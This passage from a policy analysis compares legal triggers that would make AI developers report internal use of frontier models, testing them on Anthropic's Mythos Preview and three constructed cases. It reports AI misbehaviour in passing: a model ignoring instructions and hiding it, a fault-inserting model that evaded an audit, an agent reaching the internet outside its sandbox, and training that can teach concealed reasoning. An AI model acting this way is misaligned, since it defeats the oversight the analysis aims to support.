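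The blueprint would cover a company that has trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. SB 53 exempts such a laboratory from its internal-use summaries.

The blueprint does not define a "material" shift. It leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, arguing that broad statutory categories can survive changes in how companies develop AI. The regulator could therefore set a number, such as a 10-point change since the last report, and revise it later. Until the regulator set one, developers would have to interpret "material" themselves. The trigger is also narrow. Giving a helpful-only model to 500 more employees might create a serious risk of misuse without automating any research. The blueprint's safety standards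 and government examinations would apply to that use, but it might not trigger a four-day report.

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. The group singles out research automation because it can speed up every other risk, it reduces human oversight as it grows, and companies hold the evidence on whether AI's self-improvement will accelerate or stall. To encourage candor, the framework would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure alone.

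Strauss and colleagues, writing for the Social Science Research Council, would use the SEC's forms and keep investors as the audience. Besides the incident report on Form 8-K, they want a permanent section on AI in each company's annual report, covering strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. This section could describe routine internal use that never leads to an incident, but only once a year and as far as investors would care. In response to calls for technical triggers, they argue that focusing on material effects instead of abstract capabilities will discipline how companies deploy AI. This is less likely when the harm falls mainly on people other than the company and its investors.

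### What developers publish voluntarily

Anthropic has published some of the information that these proposals would require. It issued a general risk report in February 2026 and, in April, a separate update on the risk of misaligned behavior by Mythos Preview. Many of the recommendations by Delaney and colleagues build on such assessments. The reports can contain unflattering facts. In the February report, Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough to defend against sophisticated insiders. In the April update, it discussed an accident in which training had affected the model's written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning, and Anthropic was unsure how much the accident had changed the model's behavior.

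Charnock and colleagues found other examples. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September 2026, two leading developers published separate disclosures within a week about AI's growing role in building its successors.

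The companies choose what triggers these reports, often a public announcement. Anthropic published its update on Mythos Preview in the month it announced the model, although staff had been using it since February. Anthropic also has a trigger tied to internal use. It tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company, but this review was internal, and Anthropic described it publicly only in April. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, it might not have published either document.

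Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for models that have "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which is closer to a trigger based on privileged access. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the main reason self-regulation is unstable, and its blueprint would let developers contribute to federal standards but not set them. The group notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI's separate request to amend SB 53 would add monitoring for potential security incidents, not reports on routine internal use.

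### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal bills described here. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It resembles SB 53 but has a lower threshold for incidents, because it treats unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

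The bill does not define loss of control. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorized internet access in May 2026. A developer could reply that an agent was never out of control if it reached the internet only briefly and staff could still shut it down.

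The bill would also require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, even for routine use. SB 53 requires this only for decisions to use a model "extensively". Large developers would also report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Like SB 53, this provision would be triggered by catastrophic risk, so it would mostly miss a speed-up in research.

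Three other features would limit what the government learned about internal use. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, so a laboratory with no sales would be exempt from these duties however much it spent. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and deployment excludes internal use, as in SB 53. New permissions inside the company would therefore not count as a substantial modification. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

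Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that filed a required report 30 days late could owe $30 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for the whole violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal law, but New York's new office could probably no longer write its own rule on when internal use becomes extensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a narrower override, in which complying with federal law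 would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

### Other federal proposals

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the House on June 25, would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The duty to report dangerous capabilities resembles the rule on danger thresholds that California dropped from SB 53. This duty would reveal a risky internal model only if the law covered unreleased models and the developer tested them.

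Senator Mark Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition includes models that someone could modify to reach that level. It also includes systems that combine several models, so a developer could not avoid coverage by training two smaller models to work together, as it arguably could under SB 53. But a developer can easily count computation in advance, whereas it may not know what a model can do until staff have used it for some time.

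Other proposals would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a role in AI disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators proposed a measure in September under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require a federal commission to set transparency requirements within a year of enactment, in consultation with other agencies and outside experts. The effect on internal use would depend largely on whether those requirements covered models that the public cannot use.

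Several drafts would override state laws more openly. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, from June, proposed to do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A draft by Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has released a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

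The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law will then lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

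## Possible designs tested on the same internal deployments

The triggers in current laws and proposals follow six basic designs. A developer must report when:

- it judges an internal use to be material;
- a model's training passes a set amount of computation;
- an internal model is more capable or riskier than the best model it has released;
- a model takes on privileged tasks, more autonomy or a larger share of the company's computing power;
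- a listed incident occurs;
- a fixed date arrives.

None of these designs works for every internal use. Their weaknesses are easiest to compare when the designs are tested on the same deployments. Claude Mythos Preview comes first because Anthropic has published its dates.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of the model, the first time it had done so, according to its *System Card* (2026). It had seen signs early in training that the model would be very capable, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. Staff received an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, and limited access to selected partners working on cyber defense.

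Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff used the model for research, model training and security. The model often worked as an autonomous agent, though it could not manage access controls. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously harmful autonomous actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

| Design | Start of the deadline | First report due |
|---|---|---|
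| Materiality standard, four business days | Anthropic's decision that the use is material | March 2 if it decided on the first day; never if it considered the risk immaterial |
| Training computation, two weeks | Training passes the threshold | March 10 or earlier, if training passed the threshold before staff had the model |
| Comparison with the best released model, 14 days | First day of staff use | March 10 |
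| Type of use, 14 days | First privileged task | March 10, if that task came on the first day |
| List of incidents, 24 hours | Discovery of a listed incident | Depends on the incident |
| Quarterly report | Fixed date | Between February 24 and late May |
| Public release, for comparison | Announcement | April 7 |

The comparison with released models gives the clearest result, because Anthropic itself called Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The computation threshold might have triggered a notice even sooner, but that notice would not have described how staff were using the model.

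A list of incidents could have worked if it included rule-breaking that a model tries to hide. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions to get around an obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of outputs, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model was also dishonest about this or made it harder to notice. Even at that rate, a company whose agents produced 50 million outputs a month could find up to 100 cases, and it would have to group them by cause to keep the reports manageable.

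Even the release date is debatable. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, quotes company statements that some partners had used the model for several weeks by April 7. A rule that counted the first outside use as a release, as SB 53 generally does, might therefore have required a report in March.

Under a quarterly rule, chance determines whether a report falls due during a short internal deployment. If reports are due every 91 days, the probability that one falls within a 42-day internal period is 42/91, or 46%. If they are due every six months, it is 23%. Anthropic's schedule was close to the worst case, since it apparently published its first general risk report on February 24, the day staff received Mythos Preview. Its policy calls for a new report every three to six months, so the next one could have come as late as August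 24.

Reports issued on a fixed schedule reveal models that a release-based rule would miss. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covered two internal models, one of them for internal use only. The internal-only model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's best model at the time. The August report also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

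### Deadlines that wait for the developer's decision

Anthropic's voluntary rules combine a materiality standard with a comparison to released models. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on February 24, Anthropic committed to publishing an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. Any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically met this standard.

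If Anthropic had made this determination on the first day, the analysis would have been due on March 26. Anthropic published it on April 7, which was on time only if the company made the determination on or after March 8, or never made it.

The forum post said it was unclear whether Anthropic had broken this promise, because the policy set no deadline for the determination and did not define "significant". Anthropic found that the risk was "very low" but "higher than for previous models". That seems to go beyond the risk from public models, but a very low risk may not be significant. The post made a stronger case that Anthropic had missed a separate duty to publish an analysis when it gave the model to its first partners. Commenters disagreed over that too, since "public deployment" could mean access for the general public.

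The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still starts the 30-day period when the company makes its determination. It improves the baseline by comparing an internal model with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public, so Anthropic can't raise the baseline without publishing a risk analysis. But the trigger for internal models now covers only risks from misaligned models and automated research. An internal model that made it easier to build a biological weapon but was otherwise ordinary would not require a separate analysis.

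A law could avoid most of this dispute by starting the deadline on the day employees first use a model. A developer can argue for months about whether a risk is significant, but its access records show when employees first used the model.

### Three constructed cases

Mythos Preview was a large and obvious advance. Many internal uses are less obvious, so the designs also need to be tested on harder cases. In the three cases below, every model crossed the computation threshold during its original training, and quarterly reports are due at the start of week 1 and the end of week 13. A report is late if it arrives more than 30 days after the risk increased.

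**A coding agent that improves gradually.** An unreleased agent starts with a score of 50 out of 100 on a coding test, the same as the company's best product. Engineers update it every week, and each update adds one point, so it scores 62 after 12 weeks. It also takes on nine new kinds of privileged work. Eight are minor, such as tidying the settings files for training runs. The ninth is grading answers that the company will use to train its next model.

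**A helpful-only version with few users.** Six researchers spend four weeks testing a version of a released model that no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to know how much it would help someone with a dangerous virology protocol.

**A released model that controls training.** The company lets a model start, change and stop training runs without an engineer's approval. Customers already use this model, and the company has not modified it.

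| Design | Coding agent | Helpful-only version | Model that controls training | Likely to be over-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality standard | Missed | Probably missed | Depends on the developer | Trivial uses at cautious companies |
| Training computation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Large models that staff barely use |
| Comparison with released models | Caught | Caught, if safeguards count | Missed | Brief tests of each stronger version |
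| Type of use | Caught, but over-reported | Probably missed | Caught | Minor new tasks |
| List of incidents | Missed | Missed | Missed until something goes wrong | Harmless rule-breaking in tests |
| Quarterly report | Late | Caught, late or missed | Late, if it starts early in the quarter | Quarters in which little changed |

The coding agent reaches 55 points after the fifth update. If the law requires a report within 14 days once a model is 5 points ahead of the best product, the regulator hears of it in week 7, six weeks before the quarterly report. A developer applying a materiality standard could easily compare each version only with the one before, which would hide the change.

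A test score doesn't measure everything that changes in this case. Anthropic tested its safety audit on a model that researchers had trained to insert faults in code, but only once the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, although the company's monitoring caught it. Anthropic pointed out that such a model would do no harm until its internal use changed, for instance because staff gave it a new tool. A regulator therefore has reason to ask about new tools and tasks even when scores barely move. Under the test of use, however, the developer would file nine reports to disclose one important change.

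The helpful-only version is no more capable than the product on sale, so a pure capability test misses it. A test of risk, which Delaney and colleagues recommend, catches it because it lacks safeguards. The privileged-task test probably misses it because the researchers are evaluating the model instead of having it do the company's work, though a strict regulator might call the evaluation safety research. Its share of the company's computing power would be tiny. A quarterly report that lists only the models in use on the reporting date might miss it, since the chance that the date falls within the four weeks is 28/91, or 31%. To catch it, the report would have to list every model used since the previous report.

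For the model that controls training, only the test based on use triggers disclosure promptly without relying on the developer's judgment. The model's score, its safeguards and the computation behind it haven't changed, so tests based on them aren't triggered. An incident list triggers disclosure only after a training run has gone wrong.

### Who can verify each trigger

A trigger is worth little if only the developer can tell whether it has occurred.

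| Design | Who can verify it | Tactic that defeats it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality standard | Someone who can read internal discussions | Deciding late, or never | Deadline for the decision, with written reasons for not reporting |
| Training computation | Auditor with computing records, or the cloud provider | Training two models that work as one | Combine models that work together |
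| Comparison with released models | Evaluator with access to both models | Weak testing, or a baseline that moves | Independent retests against the last reported model |
| Type of use | Evaluator with permissions and logs | Nominal human approval | Define autonomy by what the agent can do |
| List of incidents | Evaluator with monitoring data, and sometimes the victim | Leaving activity unmonitored | Minimum requirements for monitoring |
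| Quarterly report | Anyone can see that a report is missing; checking it requires access | Short uses between dates, or a longer schedule | Cover the whole period, on dates the regulator sets |

A developer can test a model poorly without acting in bad faith. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. The company thought the effect was probably small. But a developer that had to report any model 5 points ahead of its products would have little reason to correct a testing method that produced a low score.

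The same review shows that a developer can extend deadlines it sets for itself. Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It argued that more time would prevent rushed, poor-quality tests, which is a fair point about tests but a poor reason to delay a simple list of models. California's "reasonable schedule" leaves developers room to extend their own intervals in the same way.

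A model's share of a company's computing power depends on the unit used to measure it. Charnock and colleagues would accept arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), averaged over a month. A large internal model might produce 10% of a company's tokens while using 40% of its chip time. If a law set the threshold at 25% and let developers choose the unit, the company could choose tokens and avoid filing. To prevent this, the law would have to name one unit for all developers.

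### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators worked inside both companies in 2026, so there is some evidence of what they can verify. METR had enough access to Anthropic's data and staff to estimate how quickly the company was improving its models. The same access would let an evaluator confirm most of the facts behind a bright-line trigger, such as who used a model or when it gained a permission.

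Judgments were harder to verify because much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was ambiguous. An evaluator could therefore check a rule about permissions more reliably than one about "material" acceleration. A regulator relying on such a study would need the unredacted version.

The investigation at OpenAI was less useful for this purpose because the company limited its scope. METR and Redwood Research saw no agent activity from before late June, so they could not have established whether OpenAI should have filed a report in May. A law that relies on evaluators should specify which records they may see and from how far back.

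The July version of Anthropic's policy also sets terms for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete report and comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions hide anything material to their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, must approve the reviewers.

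However, Anthropic must arrange a full review only if its models have passed a high threshold for automating AI research and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks for one. The company's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether the first two conditions apply, so verification depends on the same kind of judgment it should be checking.

A 30-day review would also have been slow for Mythos Preview. If reviewers had received a report on March 10, their comments would have been due on April 9, two days after the announcement. Evaluators with permanent access could start checking immediately, and the METR employee's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring suggests they could find problems fairly quickly.

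Permanent access would also help with the hardest question, which is whether a developer has left a model off its list. Suppose an evaluator picks *n* agent tasks at random from the company's logs, and an unlisted model ran a fraction *f* of all tasks. The chance that the sample includes at least one of its tasks is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An evaluator who checks 50 random tasks has a 92% chance of finding a model that ran 5% of the work, but only about a 5% chance of finding a helpful-only version that ran 0.1%. Random checks would probably reveal a heavily used agent but miss the six researchers' use of the helpful-only version in the second case. To find that use, the evaluator would have to compare the list with the company's stored model versions and the records of who can open them.

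Anthropic plans to make this kind of checking easier by keeping central logs of all critical AI development, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February policy, cautions that the goals in the company's safety roadmap are not hard commitments. A legislature could require developers to keep such logs, whatever disclosure trigger it chose.

### A low trigger for a short notice

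No single trigger caught all three constructed cases in time, so a law would need to combine triggers. With a calendar report and a list of incidents, which is close to what California has, the regulator would eventually learn about most uses, but often late for changes that cause no immediate harm. Adding a comparison with released models and a test of use would catch all three cases within weeks, but would also produce many unnecessary reports.

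A tiered design would keep these sensitive triggers but make the first report very short. A developer would send the regulator a confidential notice within 14 days when:

- staff first use a new model above the computation threshold;
- anyone gets access to a version with fewer safeguards;
- a model gains a listed permission, such as changing a training run without approval;
- a model scores 5 points higher on an agreed test than the version last reported.

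The notice would fit on a page. It would name the model and give the date, the number of users, the systems the model can reach and any safeguards it lacks. It would contain no safety case or new test results, so the developer would not have to choose between a late notice and a rushed evaluation.

The second tier would use a materiality standard, with a regulator in the investor's place, to determine when the developer had to send a full safety case. The regulator could also demand one after reading the notice. A similar standard could determine what goes into a quarterly public summary, once the developer has removed trade secrets and security details.

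For Mythos Preview, the notice would have been due by March 10. If the regulator had taken a week to ask for the safety case and given Anthropic two weeks to send it, the regulator would have received it on March 31, a week before the announcement. The notice requirement would also apply to each constructed case: the coding agent after its fifth update, the helpful-only version because of its missing safeguards, and the released model because of its new permission.

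The order of the tiers matters because if the developer decided on materiality first, a wrong decision would leave the regulator with no information, as in New York City when an employer decides that the hiring law doesn't cover its software. If the notice comes first, the regulator already knows that the model exists when the developer claims that its use is unimportant, and can ask why. Developers would still have to list the models they consider exempt, since a use could fall outside all four conditions.

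For example, a developer could run ten times as many copies of an agent it had already reported, with the same score and permissions, without meeting any of the four conditions. A fifth condition could require a notice when the share of chip time spent on internal AI work has risen by 10 percentage points since the last notice. I expect companies would resist this condition most, because it comes closest to revealing their research plans.

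The number of notices seems manageable. If five developers each sent 12 a quarter and an official spent half a day on each, the 60 notices would take 30 working days. If one in ten led to a full safety case that took ten days to review, those six would take another 60 days. At 60 working days per person per quarter, the office would need one and a half full-time reviewers. These figures are guesses, but ten times the work would still require only 15 people.

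### Objections to a tiered design

A one-page notice takes little time to write, but a developer must first know that there is something to report. Research teams create many short-lived versions of a model, and somebody would have to track which ones had fewer safeguards. That burden could discourage safety research. Researchers use helpful-only versions to find out how dangerous a model is, and if every experiment required a notice, some might settle for the ordinary version and get less reliable results.

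The law could reduce this problem by accepting one standing notice for all helpful-only versions of a model, with an update if the number of users or the purpose changed. Delaney and colleagues would likewise let a developer report only the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the same argument applies to the rest. They would also let it cite recent evaluations that remain valid. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks they suggest are hard to run reliably, and would require new scores only for major updates or every 90 days. The 5-point condition above would need a test that takes less effort to run than those benchmarks, but such a test is easier to game.

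The notices would give one state emergency agency a list of the most powerful unreleased models, what they can access, and which safeguards they lack. That list could leak, and foreign intelligence services would want it. Anthropic concedes that its own protections for model weights are not designed to stop the most capable nation-state attackers, and the agency is unlikely to have better security.

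The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the notices short. A rival who obtained a stolen notice would learn that a model exists, which is commercially valuable, but not how to defeat its monitoring. Officials or evaluators could read the more sensitive parts of a safety case on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. But the regulator would then have fewer records of its own if a dispute arose.

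With confidential notices, one company's progress in automation is less likely to prompt its competitors to race, although a leak or a badly written public summary could still do so. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some details after a short delay and describing computing power only in general terms.

Secrecy can encourage racing too, because a company that can't see what its competitors are doing may assume the worst. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety measures, delaying development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case that their most capable models are safe. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies. A regulator that had seen every developer's safety case could at least confirm whether all the developers had met a common standard, without revealing how. No one knows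 whether companies would slow down because of such a confirmation.

I find the objection that regulators cannot use the reports the hardest to answer. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the potential violations in documents that anyone could read, and a safety case for a frontier model is far more technical than a table of hiring rates. The law should at least provide that a regulator's silence is not approval, so that developers cannot cite it in their defense.

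There is some evidence that specialist government teams can do useful work. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK and US governments' AI institutes access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The institutes found several ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. But the institutes are national bodies with technical staff, while the office that receives California's reports handles emergencies of every kind.

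*Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports by importance among the choices California must make early. States must also decide early how to sort notices of internal use. A state without its own experts could pay for an evaluator at each developer and have its officials decide only when to demand a safety case. It would need to choose the evaluators, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice. Until it has either expert staff or evaluators, it would file most notices without assessing them. After an accident, the notices would still give investigators a dated record of which models the company had, who could use them and what they could change.
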